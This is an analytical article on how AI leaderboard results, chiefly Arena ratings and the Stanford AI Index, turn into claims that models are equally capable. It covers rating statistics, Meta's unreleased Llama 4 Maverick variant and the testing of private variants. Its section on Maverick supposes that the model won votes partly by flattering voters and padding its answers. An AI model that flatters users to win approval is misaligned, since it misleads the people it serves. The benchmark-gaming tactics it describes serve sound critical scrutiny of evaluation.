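# How Claims of Equal AI Capability Travel from Leaderboards to Investors and Policymakers

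## What leaderboards measure and what "equal" can mean

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their results on a test. Most entries on the best-known leaderboards are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some leaderboards use exam questions with one right answer, some use programming tasks that a computer can check, and some use votes by members of the public. Developers quote leaderboards when they launch a model, journalists repeat the figures, and banks and government advisers use them to judge which company or country is ahead.

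When two models are close together on a leaderboard, someone usually concludes that they are equally capable. Such a statement is a parity claim. It can concern two models or all the leading models of two countries, and a lot of money can depend on it. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, remarked that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the scores of one voting site, now called Arena.

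### From votes to rating points

Arena opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to LMSYS, a collaboration of university researchers. The project later took the name LMArena and became a company. On 22 November 2026, its main text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

In a single contest, or "battle", a visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking the better answer, declaring a tie or pressing a button marked "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter could not see the names, so a well-known brand should gain nothing from its reputation.

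Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models meet harder opponents than others. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. The method gives every AI model one positive number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the method assumes that A wins with probability a/(a + b). A computer then searches for the strengths that make the actual record of votes most probable. Arena's rating points are these strengths on a logarithmic scale: 400 times the base-10 logarithm, plus a constant. If d is the gap in rating points between two models, b/a equals 10^(-d/400), and the assumption becomes:

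expected win rate of the higher-rated model = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

A model that leads another by d points has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400)). That is 51.4% for a gap of 10 points, 55.7% for 40 points and 64.0% for 100 points. Even a model 100 points ahead should therefore lose about 36 battles in a hundred.

The constant drops out of the formula, so only the differences between models' ratings are meaningful. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* explains that the rescaling puts the scores in the same range as chess ratings and calls it "purely cosmetic".

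The formula also needs a convention for ties. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, count a tie as half a win for each side, so their "win rate" is strictly an expected score. On Arena's text board in mid-November 2026, first place led hundredth by 87 points, which gives the leader an expected score of only 62% against the hundredth model. On a version of the board that leaves out ties, the gap between first and hundredth is 113 points, which raises the figure, but still only to about 66%.

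Other choices also affect the scores. Arena adjusts for answer style, such as length and formatting, because voters may reward presentation as well as content. One Xiaomi model ranked 11th on the unadjusted Arena board in late October and 31st on the adjusted one in mid-November, though newer models accounted for a few of those places. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced that votes from a new kind of battle, which starts inside an ordinary chat, would count too. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so it added terms to the fit to cancel both biases.

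### How sure the numbers are

Every rating is an estimate based on a sample of votes, and Arena's full board shows a margin of error beside it. In mid-November the top two models, both from Google, were rated 1,526 ± 10 and 1,522 ± 5. The ± marks a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratings consistent with the votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the boards, computes 95% intervals in its worked example, and intervals computed this way should contain the true value 95 times in 100.

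Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of votes. The runner-up had 20,779 votes, nearly five times the leader's 4,273, so its interval was about half as wide. On one of Arena's smaller boards, the leader had only 605 votes and an interval of ± 25.

This kind of interval covers only random variation in the sample of votes, not changes in who votes, what they ask or how Arena processes the results. In July 2025, for instance, Arena began to give more weight to battles between models that had been paired less often. It reported wider intervals and said to expect more ties, although no model had become better or worse.

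Beside each model's rank, Arena lists a rank spread, the best and worst positions that all the models' score intervals allow. It treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. This rule is generous enough to tie models whose score intervals do not overlap. The runner-up, at 1,522 ± 5 (1,517 to 1,527), has a spread of 1 to 3, and an Anthropic model, at 1,507 ± 6 (1,501 to 1,513), has a spread of 3 to 10. They count as tied because either could be third.

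### What the votes are good evidence for

A preference ranking, which is built from votes between pairs of answers, is good evidence of which answers people like on the prompts they bring. Other tests struggle to provide this evidence. Leaderboards based on multiple-choice questions, for example, cannot assess open-ended writing, which has no single right answer (Michigan Engineering, 2025). Arena has many voters, who do not see the models' names and who bring new questions every day, so a developer cannot simply train a model on the answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) analysed the prompts and votes of the early site to check their diversity and quality.

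Arena's voters are unpaid volunteers, and nobody requires them to check a citation or run a long calculation. If two answers look equally good and one is wrong, voters may well miss the error. Arena is fairly open about its scope. The question at the top of its text board is which model is best at "everyday chat", and it keeps separate boards for tool use, web development, search and other work.

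Voters themselves may also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs in which both models had stayed fixed, such as dated releases and models with published parameters. Any change in the verdicts on such a pair must come from something other than the models. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

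Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the result. Individual voters grew harsher by 1.90 points a month, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet when voters picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). It moved somewhat in 2023, when there were few votes. The data end in August 2024 and don't show whether voters had higher standards or read more closely.

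Arena's ranking rests on relative choices, which held steady while people's standards for an acceptable answer rose. This mostly supports using Arena for parity claims. But its ratings don't show whether the answers were good enough, so two models can be level whether voters like both or keep rejecting both.

### Fixed tests and combined scores

On a headline benchmark, by contrast, every model gets the same questions or tasks and receives one score, usually the percentage solved. In September 2026 Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web-programming framework, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 had each solved 58 of 63 runs on its test, or 92%. Their scores were equal, but the full set of runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1 and $120 with Opus 5, and the median run took 5.4 minutes with Fable 5.1 and 9.7 minutes with Opus 5.

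The score is also less precise than it looks. If the 63 runs were independent, a standard 95% interval for 58 successes would run from about 83% to 97%, which includes the 84% scored by fifth-place GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs are not independent, because the test has only 21 tasks and each model attempts them repeatedly, so the real uncertainty about how a model would do on other tasks is probably larger.

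A composite index averages several benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a mix of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category worth a quarter of the total. Most of the material is English text. Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model results, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall, with 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general tasks.

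A model that scored 26 in every category would get the same total. It would score twice as high on the science tests and much lower on the office work, which would matter to a laboratory or an accounts department choosing between the two. Equal totals also occur in practice: Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small Chinese model, scored 52 on the index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. He called this astonishing, which seems fair, although it shows only that the two models' weighted averages are equal. More elaborate methods exist, such as item response theory, which estimates a model's ability and the difficulty of each question together.

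### Four meanings of "equal"

People who call two models equal can mean at least four things:

1. Adjacent in rank. No other model sits between them in the table.
2. Not shown to differ. The data are too thin, or the gap too small, to say which is better.
3. Equal within a margin. The data rule out any difference larger than an amount that someone fixed in advance. This amount is the equivalence margin.
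4. Interchangeable for a use. Someone with a particular job to do could swap one for the other and lose nothing that matters.

In an invented example, a preference ranking places the model Alder 30th with a score of 1,480 ± 8 and the model Birch 31st with 1,472 ± 9. Their intervals overlap, and the 8-point gap has its own margin of about 12 points (the square root of 8² + 9², if the two errors are independent). The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from Birch 4 points ahead to Alder 20 points ahead, so the votes do not show that the models differ.

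Suppose a buyer had decided beforehand that a gap of up to 10 points, which means winning up to 51.4% of battles, was too small to matter. The votes have not shown that the models are equal within that margin either, because Alder could be 20 points ahead. More votes might settle the question, and formal equivalence tests are designed to answer it.

The buyer is a law firm that wants every payment deadline pulled out of long contracts. It tries both models on 200 of its own files. Alder misses a deadline in 3 of them and Birch in 31. The models are far from interchangeable for this job, and more votes on everyday chat would not have revealed the difference.

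The most important mistake here is to treat a failure to find a difference between two models as proof that they are equal. A test with only fifty votes will fail to separate almost any two models, so by that standard anyone could prove parity by collecting less data. Conversely, if millions of votes put Alder 3 points ahead of Birch, with an interval of ± 1, the two models would differ but still be equal within the buyer's 10-point margin.

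Checking whether intervals overlap is a poor test even of the weaker claim. On Arena's mid-November board, an Anthropic model scored 1,507 ± 6 and a Google model 1,497 ± 4, so their intervals just touch at 1,501. A reader who checks for overlap would call this a draw, but the votes favour the Anthropic model, because the gap is 10 points and the margin of error on that gap is only about 7.

If two models each draw with a third, they do not necessarily draw with each other. The leader at 1,526 ± 10 overlaps with a Meta model at 1,511 ± 6, which overlaps with another Anthropic model at 1,503 ± 3, but the leader's interval lies wholly above that of the Anthropic model. Someone who linked neighbouring models in this way down the whole board could falsely conclude that first place equals hundredth. This is a risk in claims about countries, where a writer has dozens of models on each side and can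 pick a convenient pair.

Finally, two models may be interchangeable for a particular use even when they rank far apart on a leaderboard. If a shop only wants to sort customer emails into five folders, the first- and hundredth-ranked models may both do it almost perfectly.

### How a result travels

A score rarely reaches an investor or a minister directly. It passes along a reporting chain from the test to the evaluator's page, to a company announcement or institute report, to an analyst or journalist, and then to the person who acts on it. The uncertainty, the task, the model version and the date tend to get lost along the way.

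Information about uncertainty can be lost the first time a leaderboard result is summarized. Arena's full leaderboard shows intervals and rank spreads, but its overview page of 22 November had columns for score, cost and price and none for the interval. That page listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527, "7 points above rank 2". A 7-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.0% against the second-ranked model, and a few days earlier the intervals of the top two models had overlapped.

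Companies and institutes then choose which result to quote, and under what name. Even an accurate name can cover versions that perform differently. When LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) first rated two versions of GPT-4 separately, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. By the formula above, that gap implies a 57% win rate for the older version, yet a headline about "GPT-4" could have used either score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a developer who wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, though developers may still test several unreleased variants privately.

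Analysts simplify the rankings further. In July 2026, MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a weekly for the bank's clients, printed a table of the world's top five models that listed only rank and model. It gave the date and source, and a footnote explained that the ranking came from users' prompts and votes, which is more than many news stories offer. But the heading was about global rankings of AI language models, and a client who skipped the footnote would not have learned that the ranking was mostly about chat. The table also didn't show how close the models were. On Arena's November board, Claude Fable 5, first on the bank's list, was 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was fourth. The footnote gave the same totals, over 250 million conversations and over 3.5 million votes, as MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026).

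The date of a ranking matters because leaderboards change quickly. By 22 November Claude Fable 5 was sixth, behind newer models. Evaluators also sometimes revise their scores. On 12 July Arena recalculated Fable 5's ratings on four of its boards using only votes from 1 July onwards, so a rating copied on 11 July is based on different votes from one copied on 13 July.

The scale of a composite index can change between versions. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below when Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0, whereas the best had scored 73 on the previous version. Artificial Analysis (2026) then upgraded three of the component tests in June, dropped another and changed the weights, and version 5 has since replaced that revised version. The 52 that Willison quoted in August and Mistral Large 4's 26.0 come from different tests, so comparing them does not show that one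 model is twice as good as the other.

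## Llama 4 Maverick: a high rank for a model that was not released

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run or modify them. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were closed, so a top Arena rank for Maverick would have meant that a free download had nearly caught up with them. Meta's announcement cited an Arena score high enough for second place, but the score came from a version of Maverick that Meta had not released.

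### From announcement to correction

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) claimed that Maverick had a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417" on Arena. The wording was accurate, but a ratio of performance to cost should use figures for the same model. Meta took the score from a version it did not release, not from the Maverick it invited readers to download a few lines later.

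Coverage soon dropped the word "experimental". Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models* had a headline about beating GPT-4o and Grok 3 on Arena, and its summary attributed the 1,417 points to "the Llama 4 Maverick model". Specialists made the same mistake. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* put Maverick in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He then added an update saying that he had missed the wording and that the ranked model was not the released one.

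Users had noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than on other services, even with the settings Meta recommended. The Interconnects newsletter post *Llama 4* traced the difference to the same sentence in the announcement and called Meta's presentation "sneaky". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's own materials described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality", as TechCrunch first reported.

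Arena responded on 7 April that Meta had customized the tested version, listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to suit human preferences and had not said so clearly enough. It added that Meta had not interpreted its rules as it expected developers to. In the same statement, which Willison reproduced the next day, Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles, promised to rank the downloadable version and said it would update its policies. In The Verge's view, Meta had not explicitly broken any rule. A Meta spokesperson told the site that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions.

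By 11 April, the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd on the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* noted that it was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

The low rank should also be read with care. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) pointed out that the score differences between models were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the released Maverick scored 49, against 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek V3. Its score rose to 50 a few days later, when Artificial Analysis began to accept answers phrased as "The best answer is A". A claim that Maverick was about level with GPT-4o therefore had some support, but a claim that it was level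 with Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. On a test of understanding stories 120,000 tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words), Gemini scored 90.6% and Maverick 28.1%.

### Length, formatting and flattery

The battles that Arena released suggest how the experimental version won. The Decoder found that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* found it baffling that voters preferred answers that were often wrong and far too wordy. Surge AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which it attributes to voters rewarding whatever looks competent.

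This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Beebom's reviewer gave an overall impression rather than a count. Surge AI used its own judgement to decide which votes were right, but when the prompt asks for something like a poem, a voter can disagree with Surge AI without being wrong.

Arena's style control tries to measure the effect of presentation across all the votes. The ordinary fit explains each result by the two models' strengths alone. Style control adds terms for how the two answers differ:

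log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + (length effect × difference in length) + (formatting effect × difference in formatting)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. The computer estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together. If longer answers win more often across the site than the models' strengths predict, the length effect is positive, and a model that always writes long answers gets less credit for its wins.

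Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles, a lead of 70 rating points, and A's answers are always twice as long. Suppose also that when two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is twice as long wins 57% of the time, an advantage of 49 points. Style control would subtract those 49 points, leaving A with a lead of 21 points, or an expected win rate of 53%.

With style control, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. That is a much smaller drop than the one to 32nd for the released version, so length and formatting, at least as Arena measures them, explain only part of the experimental version's advantage. Flattery may explain some of the rest. Voters may favor an answer that praises their question, and correcting for length and formatting does not remove that effect. Nobody has shown how much of Maverick's score came from flattery.

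Style control can also overcorrect. Some long answers win because they cover something the short ones leave out, and the adjustment cannot fully separate that from padding.

### Private tests before the launch

Meta had also tried other versions of Llama on Arena besides the experimental one. Users had already spotted what looked like anonymous prototypes, and a commenter quoted by the blogger Zvi guessed there were seven or more. *The Leaderboard Illusion* put the number at 27.

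The paper's combined datasets cover about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, along with the models' replies about their identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in March, and 10 to Google. Another 16 on Arena's board for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. Reka, a start-up, had one, and academic laboratories had none.

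The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks, and that the study began when Cohere noticed how rarely one of its models appeared in battles.

Its main criticism is that a developer could test many variants and publish only the best score. This raises the published score even if the variants are equally good, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

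Suppose a developer tests variants that all have a true rating of 1,400 and reports only the highest score. Each test is wrong by exactly 10 points, up or down with equal chance. With one variant, the developer reports 1,400 on average. With two, the chance that both score low is one in four, so the developer reports 1,410 three times out of four and 1,390 otherwise, an average of 1,405. With three variants the average is 1,407.5, even though no model has improved.

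Real errors follow something closer to a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so the bias keeps growing. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ points, the best of N equally good variants will on average score too high by:

- 0.56σ for 2 variants
- 1.54σ for 10 variants
- 2.00σ for 27 variants
- 2.25σ for 50 variants

With σ at 10 points, a developer with 27 variants would gain about 20 points for nothing.

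"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a simulation of this for variants with an average rating of 1,200. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants, which is hard to reconcile. The paper also reports a test on the real site, where Cohere submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

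The paper also describes unequal access to Arena's data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt users send to it, so appearing in more battles gives the developer more prompts to learn from. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka.

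To test whether such data help, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, increased from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, as one would expect if it had learned to answer Arena-style questions more than it had gained general ability.

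"The Leaderboard Illusion" also counted 205 models that Arena had largely stopped showing to voters without announcing it, compared with 47 that it officially listed as retired. The ratings depend on models having opponents in common, and removing models leaves fewer of them.

### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena did not deny the private testing. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report on the study, Arena said it had helped Meta before the Llama 4 launch, as it had helped many other developers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* adds that the company's testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models since January.

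Arena also disputed several of the paper's numbers. It said that open models had 40.9% of battles and that the paper had put their share at 8.8%. The published paper gives 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6%, so the two sides roughly agree when both categories are counted. Arena also seems right that the ArenaHard result does not carry over directly to human votes, because the test has only 500 fixed items and uses a language model as the judge.

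Arena said that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped and that the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. This is also right, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who picks the highest of several scores is exploiting that noise.

The main dispute was over how much testing many variants raises the best score. Arena said that the paper's simulation used an arbitrary spread, and that testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. A rough check supports Arena's figure. On its November 2026 board, a model with 4,273 votes had a margin of ± 10 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 6 points at 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally strong variants would be expected to score about 2.25 standard deviations above their average, a gain of 14 points. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require a standard deviation of about 27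 points.

Variants could differ by that much if their developer had tuned them differently. Most of the gain would then be real, in that the chosen variant does win more votes. Arena argued that helping developers find their best model is good. But the best model on Arena is the one voters like most, and testing 27 versions gives a developer 27 chances to match their taste. The argument also assumes that the developer releases the winning version, which Meta did not do.

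Arena also pointed out that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If a rating starts 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 unbiased votes would cut the error to about 5.5 points, and 27,000 votes would cut it to about 1. But the bias is largest at launch, when companies announce their models and journalists write about them.

Arena first responded with a post saying that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. This disappointed Willison, who objected that developers could still submit dozens of models and leave the lower scores unpublished, which rewards gaming and hides useful information about how good each company is at building models.

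Arena did promise to mark retired models and to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The label would stay until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Meta's 27 variants would have triggered it. Arena's current rule ties early scores to the model that the developer will release, which directly addresses the Maverick problem. The paper had gone further, recommending that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and strictly limit how many variants a developer may test at once.

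### How few votes decide first place

The top of a preference ranking can depend on very few votes, even without selection among variants. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings exactly.

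Deleting just two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model. Both deleted votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect on ratings. If a model is expected to win 90% of its battles against an opponent, one loss lowers its rating nine times as much as one win raises it.

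The researchers ran the same check on other rankings:

| Ranking | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is less fragile because it used 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also included only six models, so its leader may have been further ahead. Rankings outside AI can be fragile too. Measured by the share of results deleted, the basketball ranking is more fragile than every AI ranking in the table except Chatbot Arena's.

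Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to added and reversed votes. On an Arena dataset of the same size, they could change the leader by reversing 3 votes, deleting 5 or adding 9. Huang and colleagues needed only 2 deletions, but both searches are approximate and can miss a smaller set. When adding votes, it was enough to choose which models met and give each win to the higher-rated one, so Arena's choice of pairings can affect the ranking as well as the votes.

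These are worst cases, in which someone picks the votes that matter most. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall order barely moved. In a stricter test, the challenger had to finish ahead by more than the confidence intervals. This took 13 times as many vote changes on average, though several rankings still failed the test.

So a claim that one model "leads" another on Arena can be nearly meaningless, even though people bet money on which model ranks first. These results give more support to claims that closely ranked models are equal, since they confirm that the votes barely separate them. But they give no reason to think that a few votes could have moved the released Maverick from 32nd place to second.

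### Comparisons between related models

A different kind of error affects models from the same family. Arena's formula assumes that the gap between two models' ratings determines the odds that one beats the other, whichever models they are. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They sorted pairs of models by how closely related they were, excluded ties, and compared how lopsided the votes were with what the ratings implied.

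The formula predicted results between unrelated models well. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for two versions of one model, 1.26 times for different sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed effects in the same direction, but there were too few votes to determine the size of each effect.

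This is probably because similar answers differ in only a few details, so voters who see a difference tend to agree about which is better. Personal taste matters more when two answers are very different. Votes between versions of one model were also more likely to be ties (44%) than votes between unrelated models (35%).

This matters most to a company checking whether its new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues found that the ordinary ratings put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, and the correction is tiny for small gaps. A model with a 10-point lead is expected to win 51.4% of the time against an unrelated model and about 52.0% against another version of the same model. Most parity claims compare models from different companies, where the formula works.

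### Who pays for the ranking

Arena now earns part of its revenue from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of model performance based on its voters' feedback. By June 2026 its paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

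Investors have put in much more. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a $1.7 billion valuation and $200 million in October at a $3.1 billion valuation. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round, and the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell took part.

Arena has a fairly clear conflict of interest, because a developer that dislikes its rank can stop buying Arena's analyses, and Arena's investors want it to keep its customers. But customers pay for those analyses because people trust Arena's rankings, so favouring a customer would put Arena's business at risk. None of the studies above shows that a payment changed a rank.

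Arena responds that it is independent. In its October funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's Chinese technology news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe and behaves as people expect, and that it has begun to fill that role. It had also told critics of its private testing that its source code and millions of user interactions are public, The Decoder reported. Outsiders can use these to check how Arena turns votes into ratings, but not to find the scores of variants that a paying developer tested privately and then dropped.

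## The Stanford AI Index: how 39 rating points became a 2.7 percent gap

A year after Meta's Arena claim about a single model, Stanford University used the same leaderboard to compare models from two countries. Its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly survey of AI research, investment, performance and policy. One of the main findings of the 2026 edition, published on 13 April, was that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7%.

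Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, had 1,503 Arena points and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464. Dividing the 39-point difference by 1,464 gives the 2.7% gap. Both ratings include the style control that LMSYS (2024) introduced, so longer or more heavily formatted answers should explain little of the gap.

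### Why the percentage has no meaning

A percentage comparison needs a scale with a true zero. Nobody should call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Arena's zero is just as arbitrary, because the site could have added any other constant to its ratings:

| Change to every rating | Claude Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Lead as a percentage | Expected win rate |
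|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 55.6% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 55.6% |

The expected win rate stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 should win about 56 of every 100 battles against Dola-Seed, which is a modest advantage and the most that the two ratings can show.

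A reader who wants a percentage could calculate one from the strengths that Arena uses to compute the ratings. Unlike the ratings, the strengths have a true zero, since a model with no strength would never win. A lead of 39 points means that Claude's strength is 25% greater than Dola-Seed's, so its odds of winning are 5 to 4. This percentage still describes only how people vote on chat answers. The 25% and 2.7% figures come from the same votes, but they will probably give readers very different pictures of the gap.

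The choice of denominator is arbitrary too. Dividing by Claude's rating instead of Dola-Seed's would have given 2.6%. Stanford HAI seems to have had no fixed rule for this. In the comparison between closed and open-weight models, the lead is 3.3% in the chapter's highlights and 3.4% in the main text. Both figures are consistent with a 49-point gap, divided by the leader's rating to get 3.3% and by the other model's rating to get 3.4%.

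Percentages of rating points also make nearly every gap look small. A 10% lead over Dola-Seed would be 146 points, enough to win 70% of battles. In November 2026, the top model on Arena led the hundredth by 87 points, or only 6%. Stanford HAI remarked that the gap between the two countries had stayed "in the single digits" over the past year, but the same was true of the gap between first and hundredth place. And because the top ratings have risen, the same number of points is a smaller percentage than it used to be. A 39-point lead over a model rated 1,000 would have been 3.9%.

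The practice of reporting Arena gaps as percentages predates 2026. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reported that the American lead on Arena fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. The two decimal places suggest a precise measurement, but it is unclear what the percentages measure.

### Whether the two models were tied

A small lead can be a tie if the ratings are uncertain enough. The chapter gives no intervals for the two models, but Arena published them, and CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* preserves a copy of the leaderboard from March 2026. Its ratings are two points lower than those in the Index, which is normal for a leaderboard that changes as votes arrive. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,501 ± 6 and Dola-Seed had 1,462 ± 6, so Claude's lowest plausible rating was 27 points above Dola-Seed's highest.

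If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin of error on the gap is about 8 points, so the true lead was probably between 31 and 47 points and the models were not statistically tied. A lead in that range gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate between 54% and 57%.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed were not tied under Arena's looser rule either, which treats models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In CodeSOTA's copy of the leaderboard, Claude's spread ran from first to fourth, and Dola-Seed's started at eleventh. American companies held the first thirteen places. The highest Chinese model by then was Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max Preview, in fourteenth place and two points above Dola-Seed.

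The votes did separate the countries' best models, but "effectively closed" could still mean that the difference is too small to matter. That is a reasonable view of winning 56% of votes on everyday chat. However, that claim needs an equivalence margin, and Stanford HAI did not set one.

### Closed at 39 points, reopened at 49

The lack of a margin shows in the finding just before the one about China, where Stanford HAI said that the gap between closed and open-weight models had "reopened". The best closed model was again Claude Opus 4.6. The best open-weight model was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 1,454 points.

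That gap is 49 points, or an expected win rate of 57.0%. It is hard to see why this counts as a reopened gap if a 55.6% win rate counts as a closed one. In CodeSOTA's copy, GLM-5 had 1,455 ± 6, so its interval overlaps with Dola-Seed's, and the gap between the two Chinese models was smaller than its margin of error. Stanford HAI had reached opposite conclusions by comparing the same American model with two Chinese models that were barely distinguishable in the votes.

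The best defence of the two statements is that they describe trends, but both leads had grown. The lead of closed models grew from 7 points in August 2024 to 49, and if that counts as a reopening, so does the growth of the American lead over China. By the figures in the 2026 Index, DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trailed OpenAI's o1 by only 5 points (0.4%) in February 2025, and the gap was 39 points thirteen months later.

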